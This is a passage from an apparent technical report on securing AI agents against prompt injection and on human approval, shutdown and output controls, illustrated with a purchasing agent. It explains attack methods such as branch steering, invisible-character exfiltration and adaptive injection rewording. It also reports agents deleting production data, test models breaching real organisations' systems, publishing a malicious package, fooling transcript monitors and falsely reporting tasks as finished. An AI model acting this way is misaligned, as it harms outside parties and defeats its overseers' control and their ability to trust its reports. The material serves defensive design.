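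Other companies have had the same problem since. Crowell & Moring describe a case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem. Its prompt prohibited guessing and running destructive or irreversible commands.

### Test environments left connected to the internet

Replit's agent had too much access by design, whereas in 2026 Claude models had too much because of a mistake. Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems in exercises with fictional targets. An outside partner, Irregular, builds and helps to run some of these exercises. The models run without their usual cyber safeguards because the purpose is to measure what they can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left some of Irregular's environments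 open to the internet, and that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The earliest of these runs took place in April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not detected the activity.

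The first review covered about 141,000 runs and missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. A wider search through roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

The network setting had no adequate backup. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the environment's own settings. Neither company had adequately checked every path to the internet before the runs, and live monitoring could have exposed the open connection sooner. The prompt falsely told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

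Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to behave as intended. It revised this view in September after closer study, and now believes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Even at 30%, the model's own restraint would be a poor substitute for blocking internet access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

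Anthropic paused the cyber evaluations and resumed them under stricter rules, which it also asked partners to adopt if they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- By default, a test environment connects only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment.
- Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision.
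- Prompts state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

Anthropic's live monitor can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs. Monitors that read transcripts afterwards are a weaker backup. Anthropic found that a new set of these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. The company also found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate the four incidents.

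Sealing a sandbox does not help when the task requires internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

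An agent that can submit forms can change other people's systems, even if its own company gives it read-only access to all internal systems. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The manufacturer's purchasing agent has no browser either. If a supplier takes orders only through its website, a human buyer will have to place them, or the manufacturer will have to build a tool that can submit only that form, within the same spending limits.

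## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

The purchasing agent has no browser, but an injected instruction can still reach it through a supplier's email. Its permissions only limit the damage. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions. They can also design the system so that outside text has little or no influence over which actions the agent takes.

### Why training cannot guarantee separation

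Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model keeps instructions and data apart. Their definition of a guarantee requires trusted software outside the model to classify each input as command or data by the channel it came through, before anything runs. It also bars anything classified as data from triggering an operation reserved for commands. Computer processors already work like this, checking a permission set for each part of memory rather than inspecting the bytes there to guess whether they are a program.

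Their theorem applies to systems that use the content of a single stream of text to determine which instructions to follow. For any such system, an attacker could write text that the model has a non-zero chance of treating as a trusted instruction, because the attacker can imitate any features the model has learned to rely on. A second model that screens the same stream has the same weakness.

This result is narrow. Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof, and a one-in-a-trillion chance would count as "non-zero". They accept that training can make attacks rarer and don't claim that attackers will compromise every deployment.

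Tests confirm that successful attacks can become much rarer. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fixed, hand-written attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. On AgentDojo, SecAlign cut the success rate of attacks on an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B from 15.5% to 1.5%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 59.8% to 48.1%. SecAlign did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks build up over many steps. There, 45.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 82.1% without it.

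Even a low success rate matters if attackers can try often. If each malicious email has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

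### Which designs are most exposed

In the blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, look up a secret and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a similar test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

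- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the developer can't split it into sessions with fresh contexts, Meta advises against letting the agent run unsupervised. A person or some other reliable check should validate its actions.

The trifecta describes data theft, so its third element covers only communication. Meta's third property also includes changes such as deleting a file or paying a bill. The purchasing agent sends only order forms and standard confirmations, which offer little opportunity to leak a secret, so the company has largely dealt with the trifecta. But the agent still has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads suppliers' emails, uses internal records and places orders. Bhattarai and Vu use the name "lethal trifecta" for a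 test closer to Meta's, since theirs also includes modifying databases and writing to memory.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that it treats agents as safe if they handle untrusted input and can change things but have no sensitive access. An agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies needs no private data, yet a comment containing injected instructions could make it publish abuse. The rule is also hard to satisfy, since many useful business agents need all three properties and so depend on human approval.

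Splitting a task into sessions helps only if the first session can't pass an attacker's text to the second. If one session reads emails and writes a summary for another session that places orders, the summary could contain an injected instruction from the emails.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns makes an agent less general:

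| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a few preset actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what it finds or do anything off the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The agent can't change course, and injected text can still alter what goes into a call |
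| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer; code or another model combines the answers | The agent loses anything that doesn't fit the answer format |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools | The privileged model can't adapt to text it never sees |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a whole program, which can call tools and quarantined models | The task must be predictable enough to program in advance |
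| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The answer can't draw on details that the query left out |

Suppose ten suppliers have emailed quotes for pump seals. With map-reduce, the company runs a separate model on each email. These models can return only a price, a quantity and a delivery time, and code rejects anything except numbers within set ranges. Ordinary code then ranks the quotes. An email that falsely states that the other suppliers have withdrawn has no effect on their entries. It can still cause the model processing it to report a false price, but a dishonest supplier could quote a false price anyway. The company loses any information that has no field, such as a warning that production of the seal will end in March.

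The dual-model pattern suits a request that needs the supplier's text, such as sending an engineer a summary of the warranty terms. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the system stores it in a variable called TERMS. The privileged model then calls the email tool to send TERMS without reading it, and ordinary software inserts the text. An instruction in the quote can't make the privileged model place an order, but it can alter the summary, for example by adding a false request to approve a payment. The engineer may trust that request because it comes from the company's own agent.

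Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how to use the patterns in ten applications, without testing them in experiments, and concede that attackers can often still corrupt the content. A hidden instruction could make their email assistant encode confidential information in a reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss. A job applicant can't make the résumé screener reject rivals but can inflate their own experience, and someone can use a fake review to get one product marked with every favourable category. The medication chatbot shows only text from the official leaflet, but a user can persuade it to leave out a warning. In the medical diagnosis chatbot, a patient's prompt can distort the summary of symptoms unless the system restricts the summary to fixed fields.

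Some restrictions are weaker than they look. A file assistant that is only allowed to search for and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. A booking assistant that screens out unrelated requests may still accept a request that combines a booking with an attack.

Other designs lose useful functions. The database agent can't see its results, so it can't tell when they fail to answer the question. The customer-service chatbot refuses legitimate requests that its developers didn't foresee. The safest version of the coding agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters, so it can't learn from examples or explanations.

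### How CaMeL follows each value

The dual-model pattern has another gap when outside text supplies a value that the next action needs. For example, a buyer might ask an agent to send a technical drawing to the contact named in the latest quote. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind.

1. The privileged model reads the buyer's request, but not the quote, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python:

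```
quote = get_latest_quote("pump seals")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact", quote, type=Email)
send_file("seal_drawing.pdf", recipient=address)
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. When the first line returns the quote, the interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model finds the address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the format of an email address.
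4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the quote.
5. Before the drawing goes out, a policy for the sending tool checks the tags. If the recipient isn't already trusted, the interpreter can block the message or ask the buyer.

In a plain dual-model system, an attacker who tampered with the quote could substitute another address and receive the drawing, even though the agent took exactly the steps the buyer wanted. CaMeL catches the substitution because the tag stays with the address.

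Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks. A revised version of the CaMeL paper reported 77% completion on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67%, which is the figure *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites.

Developers of rival defences later measured bigger drops in task completion. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion from 66.3% to 43.1% with Qwen3-max, and from 59.8% to 37.1% with Llama 3.3 70B. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference from the original results, because the privileged model must write a working program without seeing the data.

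No AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL in either of these tests. CaMeL did less well on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides attacks in tool descriptions, where 12.3% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max. The privileged model needs those descriptions to write its program, so isolating it from outside documents doesn't help.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if a user pastes an attacker's text into the prompt. CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. If a program fetches a public web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone with access to the page's log can count the visits to learn the number. The second model adds cost and delay, and Li and colleagues found that CaMeL multiplied running time by about 13 on a subset of tasks. Somebody must also write and maintain a policy for every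 tool, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that users who have to approve too many actions may stop checking them.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and limits where data with each label can go. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give each value one label for confidentiality, meaning how secret it is, and another for integrity, meaning how trustworthy it is. When a program combines values *x* and *y*, the result is as secret as the more secret one and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one:

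secrecy(result) = max(secrecy(x), secrecy(y))

trust(result) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

Before a tool runs, SPA checks that the destination may receive data that secret and that the data is trustworthy enough for the action.

For example, suppose an attacker plants a false bank account number in an invoice. On Monday a user asks an agent to save the invoice's details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The user's request has high trust, but the account number has low trust because it came from outside. The payment combines the two, so it has low trust, and a payment tool that requires high trust rejects it. The tool can reject the payment on Tuesday only because SPA stored the low-trust label with the invoice details.

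Outside text can also influence an action without supplying any of its values. If a plan orders 200 seals only when an email contains the word "urgent", the sender can't change the quantity but can decide whether the order happens. SPA therefore gives the order the same low trust level as the email.

Systems differ in what they label. FIDES, an earlier design, keeps a combined label for everything its planning model has seen, so reading one untrusted email lowers the trust of every later tool call. CaMeL labels each value separately. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this approach in a small programming language, in which an address extracted from an untrusted email keeps the untrusted label. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent that has read untrusted text can keep using the tools that its new label allows, whereas the dual-model pattern would give it no tools.

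Bhattarai and Vu's design also uses labels. In their example, a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email out a private cryptographic key. The policy gate blocks the email because the key is labeled confidential and nobody has declassified it (lowered its label in a recorded step). Another of their sample rules looks too weak because it restricts access to confidential data only when the most recent input was untrusted. An injected instruction could escape the rule if the agent read something trusted before acting on it.

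Strict label checks block a lot of legitimate work because many ordinary tasks depend on outside data. SPA cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but switching on the checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the benchmark where later requests reuse earlier results, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to plans that pass outside data to actions requiring more trust.

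The purchasing agent would have the same problem because it takes the price of each order from an email. A company can let the agent do some of this work by checking outside values against trusted ones. For instance, code could raise the trust level of an invoice's account number if it matches the number on file.

### When the plan has to change

CaMeL and SPA both fix the plan before the agent reads outside text. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too rigid for general-purpose agents. One example is an agent that has to download last week's sales from a billing service whose web address has changed. With a fixed plan, the agent can only repeat the failed request, while a more useful agent would look up the new address. In debugging, each test result determines what to try next, so nobody can write a detailed plan in advance.

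AgentDojo hardly tests the ability to change a plan or policy, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require it. Fixed-plan systems may therefore do worse in practice than on the benchmark. Six tasks are also too few to account for most of the 23 percentage points that CaMeL lost with Qwen3-max. Faulty programs and overly strict policies are more likely causes.

Developers can write alternative branches into a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Injected text could not add an action to the plan, but it could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie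 notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

CaMeL's policies offer little help with this attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A policy can state who may receive an email, but it is hard to write one for clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a window or send a payment. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL without such policies and instead tried cross-checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what is on the screen. They expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

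Fixed policies can cause as much trouble as fixed plans. Xiang and colleagues criticise CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo, which requires the user to supply the recipient. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the bill, not the user. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online. An injected instruction on the web page could inflate the amount, and the policy would still allow the payment because the user named Joe.

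Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents often need to change both plans and policies during a task, and that a model will sometimes have to judge whether a change is justified. Code can't easily tell whether the billing service's new address serves the user's purpose. But the judging model should see only structured information, such as the task, the old address and the proposed one, not raw outside text, and it should answer a narrow question about that information.

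They prefer ordinary code wherever it is sufficient, and a model can help write it. For example, before the agent reads a financial web page, a model could write a check that accepts a revenue figure only if it is a number from a particular table cell. People would settle questions that depend on their preferences, such as which emails count as urgent.

This limits the weakness that led Besanson to advise against model judges, but doesn't remove it. An attacker can still choose what goes into a structured field. If a malicious web page recommends a software package with a plausible name, the judge may approve the installation. Xiang and colleagues would refer some cases like this to a person. They concede that using a model judge rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make successful attacks difficult and expensive.

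Li and colleagues' ToolFence system divides the work in a similar way. Before the agent starts, an isolated model turns the user's request into permissions. These specify which tools the agent may use, where sensitive values must come from, at what stage each call may happen and how many times. Deterministic code checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews it and can add a permission. The paper contains no experiments.

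With Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered task completion on AgentDojo only from 66.3% to 64.3%, and no attack succeeded. Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark. Removing the model that adds permissions lowered completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, and removing the checks on where values came from raised the rate of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. The permission model therefore mainly kept the agent useful, while the deterministic checks provided much of the security.

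The scope of each added permission also matters. In a banking test, permissions that named only a tool let through 89% of unauthorised calls. Adding limits on the source of values, the stage at which the tool could be used and the number of uses reduced this to 6%. Li and colleagues had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set, so the test partly favoured those limits by design. ToolFence also fails to stop many long attacks. On AgentLAB, 29.4% succeeded with Qwen3-max.

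Attackers can adapt too. Ma and colleagues had a model rewrite injected text over six rounds, using only how often each version worked as feedback. Against DRIFT, a defence that uses a model to judge instructions during the task, this raised the attack success rate on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 2.6% to 6.4%. Rewording helps attackers much less against CaMeL or against ROPE, which some of the same researchers built. Both systems track where data came from, but they still depend on correct policies.

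The risk also depends on whether the user's request names the action. Without any defence, the fixed attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases for the two kinds of request that named the action. The production manager would therefore be safer asking for "200 pump seals from the cheapest approved supplier" than telling the agent to deal with the suppliers' emails. The specific request also gives the policy gate a quantity to check.

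## Human approval, pauses and shutdown

Sometimes no rule or label can settle whether an action should go ahead, so a person has to decide. Escalation means suspending the action until a named person does. The company has to work out beforehand what triggers the suspension, what the approver sees, how long the decision may take and what happens if nobody answers.

### How a hold works

Under Besanson's €50,000 rule, a manager can approve, change or refuse a held order. After a refusal, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody answers within the 10-minute limit, the system denies the order and ends the agent's run. The managers work from nine to six on weekdays, and an on-call manager covers other times. If that person is unavailable too, the system also denies the order.

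If unanswered requests were approved by default, orders would be placed without review whenever the managers were busy. Anyone who wanted to get a bad order through could flood the queue and wait ten minutes. Denying unanswered requests by default might leave the factory without seals, but the company could reduce that risk by alerting a deputy after five minutes.

The manager needs to see the supplier, quantity and amount exactly as they appear in the tool call, along with the quote, the current stock and the rule that triggered the hold. The agent's summary is a poor substitute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their reasoning and conceal failures. It also warns of anchoring, in which people who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to agree with it. One remedy is to ask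 the manager how many seals the factory needs before showing the agent's proposed order. This takes more time, so the company might do it only for the largest orders.

### Before, during or after the action

With prior approval, the agent waits to take an action until a person agrees to it. With live supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt. With later review, a person examines what the agent has already done.

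The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before a decision takes effect. This works only if the operator has time to react. An operator could interrupt an agent that spends an hour working through 500 supplier records, but probably not one that places an order in under a second. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through.

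Later review works if the company can undo the mistakes it finds. The five o'clock hold on the agent's smaller orders gives a buyer the chance to do so. Nannini and colleagues list actions that an agent can't take back, including emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and code releases to live systems. They conclude that later review alone is not enough if the risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs a way to intervene in time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action.

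The same reasoning applies to the company's money, although an order for pump seals rarely threatens anyone's rights. Once a supplier has started making €62,000 worth of custom seals, a reviewer may be able to do little more than record the loss, so a manager has to approve the order before it goes out.

### How long an order waits

An approval point is useful only if someone can reach a decision in time. Besanson estimates the delay with a standard queueing model called M/M/c. Orders arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each of *c* reviewers can handle an average of μ orders per hour. Utilisation, ρ = λ/(cμ), is the share of the reviewers' time that the orders take up. The mean wait before a review starts is

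W = P/(cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that an arriving order finds every reviewer busy. For two reviewers, P = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ).

Besanson's simulated purchasing task has two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average, so together they can handle 20 orders an hour. Their utilisation is about 42%, so 8.4 orders are held each hour, P is about 0.25, and the mean wait is 0.25/(20 − 8.4) hours, or 1.3 minutes. At 95% utilisation, 19 orders are held each hour, P is 0.93, and the mean wait is 56 minutes, which is 43 times as long for little more than twice as many orders.

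| Utilisation | Held orders per hour | Mean wait before review | Orders still undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 8.4 | 1.3 minutes | 26% |
| 79% | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 56% |
| 95% | 19 | 56 minutes | 87% |

Besanson compares the mean wait with the reversibility window, the period in which the company can undo an action without mounting costs. The specification sets this window at 10 minutes for large orders. By that test, the system works at 42% utilisation and stops working at about 79%.

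That test is too lenient, because the manager has to finish the review within the 10 minutes, not just start it. The last column of the table uses the same model but includes the review time. Even at 42% utilisation, about a quarter of the orders would time out, mainly because the model assumes that review times vary widely and that some reviews alone take more than 10 minutes. The manufacturer could stop the timer when a manager opens the case, or extend the limit to half an hour.

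The model also assumes that every order stays in the queue until somebody decides on it. If the system automatically denies orders after 10 minutes, the queue at 95% utilisation will be shorter than the formula predicts, but only because many orders are denied before anyone decides on them. Real orders may also arrive in bursts, for instance on Monday mornings, which makes waits longer.

When an order goes through before it is reviewed, a buyer has to review it while it can still be cancelled. If the agent places a smaller order at two o'clock, the buyer has three hours before the purchasing system sends it to the supplier, which is usually enough even with a 56-minute wait. If the agent places it at half past four, a buyer can usually review it in time at 42% utilisation, but not at 95%.

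The company can shorten the queue by holding fewer orders or adding reviewers. At 95% utilisation, halving the number of held orders would cut the mean wait to 1.7 minutes, and adding a third reviewer would cut it to 2.2 minutes. Staffing is a substantial cost. In the simulation, SARC escalated about 160 of every 1,000 orders, which would take 16 hours to review at six minutes each.

### Approval fatigue

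The queueing formula does not measure whether reviewers are paying attention, and a manager who approves everything without reading it will clear the queue very quickly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that users were careless.

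Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving the command did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier missed.

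The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was making the classifier the default. Still, these explanations don't easily account for the fall within sessions.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

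In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automated decisions. It allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project without further checks. A language-model classifier reviews riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block. When it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

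In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. With this approach, reviewers can focus on such changes, but a classifier can't guarantee that an agent will follow a hard rule.

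People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. But the figures fit Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to let an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present the related changes together. This suits draft orders or unreleased code, but not a series of payments that have already gone out.

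Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves and become worse at spotting its mistakes. They collect remedies such as regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. The purchasing department could add a fake order for ten times the usual number of seals and use software to stop it from reaching a supplier. A manager who approves the order may need a break or more training.

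The company could also check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Their paper reviews research and makes proposals, so it doesn't establish how well the whole set of remedies would work for agents.

### Letting unrelated work continue

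A hold is less disruptive if the agent can continue other work in the meantime. Besanson's agent loop stops while it waits for the manager, and a timeout ends the whole run. Nannini and colleagues propose selective continuation, in which only the steps that depend on the held action wait. They argue that an organisation may otherwise reduce oversight to avoid bottlenecks.

Suppose the purchasing agent has to order the €62,000 seals, confirm that order with the supplier, buy €3,000 worth of gaskets from another supplier and prepare a stock report. The software records which steps depend on earlier ones. It suspends the seal order and its confirmation while the agent buys the gaskets and writes the report. Once the manager approves the seals, the software checks the waiting steps again against current information, because the quote may have expired or the stock may have changed.

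Nannini and colleagues would suspend only steps that need data from the held action, but steps can affect each other in other ways. If the department has €64,000 left in its budget, it can't afford both the €62,000 seals and the gaskets, even though neither order uses data from the other. The software could reserve the €62,000 while the manager decides, and suspend any order that would use that money.

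### Stopping an agent

A pause keeps the agent's place in the task so it can resume, while a shutdown ends the run. Neither should depend on the model's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues warn that some training could reward a model for evading oversight, and that the model might then do so even when its prompt forbids it. A stop switch should therefore cancel the agent's credentials and make the gate refuse new tool calls.

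Some of an agent's work may continue after it is shut down. If someone stops a purchasing agent at half past four, the orders it has placed are still in the purchasing system, which will send them to suppliers at five. A finance agent may still be reserving money for an order that will never arrive. The shutdown switch should also freeze pending orders and stop any other agents working on the same task, and someone should receive a list of unfinished actions.

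Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. If it has to cancel one order and place a better one, a shutdown between the two steps leaves the factory with no seals on order. Developers can design the system to either complete both steps or, if the supplier allows it, restore the original order. Restarting is risky too, because an agent that has lost its record of an order may place it again. A unique number for each request lets the purchasing system reject the duplicate.

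After a shutdown, staff should check the purchasing system rather than ask the agent what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. Replit's agent likewise misinformed its user about whether he could restore his database.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether emergency switches and rollbacks will always be effective, especially for agents that take irreversible actions. A switch can stop an agent from placing more orders, but it can't recall an email or force a supplier to return money. It also helps only after somebody notices a problem.

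### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

When a bad order is approved, the record shows who approved it. Nannini and colleagues report an objection by Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, in her analysis of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. She objects that a human overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" who is blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she argues that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI without having enough time or understanding to influence them. She also warns that organisations may use having an overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

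The purchasing manager could end up in the same position. Suppose the €62,000 order is the fortieth that day and the screen shows only the agent's summary. If the quote is forged, the manager is formally responsible but never had a reasonable chance to catch it.

One reply is that approvers need authority, time and information. Fink judges the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. TechDispatch similarly calls for operators to have proper training and enough authority to override the system. It also advises organisations to allow enough time for review and not to use oversight merely to have someone to hold responsible when a system fails. For the manufacturer, this means letting managers refuse an order without being penalised for slowing production, showing them the original quote and keeping their workload light enough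 that they have time to read it. Mitchell and colleagues would add that approvers should not benefit from the orders they approve, so the production manager who wants the seals shouldn't approve their purchase.

Meeting these conditions makes blame fairer, but it doesn't make people good at every task. The Harvard JOLT Digest gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots, who had come to rely on it, failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. They had the authority to take over but reacted too late.

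Fink proposes giving people tasks that suit them. She thinks people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision. The manufacturer could use code to compare the supplier's bank details and prices with its records, so that the manager only has to decide whether the factory needs the seals. If managers still approve orders in ten seconds because they have too many to review, whoever set their workload bears much of the responsibility.

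## Controls that judge outputs and results

If a bad order gets past both the gate and a hurried manager, the company can still catch it by looking at what the agent wrote, bought or caused. A gate decides only whether an action is authorised, so someone also has to check what the authorised actions lead to. Outcome-based controls do this at different times and with different evidence:

| Control | What it sees | When it acts |
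|---|---|---|
| Output filter | One message or document | Before the message leaves |
| AI judge | Whatever text and records the developer gives it | Before or after the action |
| Pre-release test | Behaviour on prepared tasks | Before the agent goes live |
| Live monitor | Tool calls and their results | During the run |
| Sampled audit | Full records of some finished runs | Days or weeks later |
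| Business measures | Errors, complaints and reversals over many runs | Weeks or months later |

### Filters and AI judges

The simplest output filters check the format of an answer. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) requires each agent to answer in fixed fields. If a code-reviewing agent instead answers "The code looks fine to me!", the software repairs the format or makes the agent try again. But a review in the right format passes even if it overlooks a serious bug.

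An output classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score the content of each message, such as an 80% probability that the message reveals confidential data. Software then blocks messages that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also blocks more harmless messages.

An AI judge is a language model that judges whether an output meets a written standard. A company could use one to check whether a rejection letter gives the same reasons as the applicant's file and is courteous, which nobody can write as a condition in code. Baracaldo gives the more serious example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. It may have contributed to cases where users became delusional and endangered their own or other people's lives. Researchers are still working out what sycophancy is, and no known method can reliably prevent it. Baracaldo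 accepts imperfect controls because they are the best available and people could die if nothing is done.

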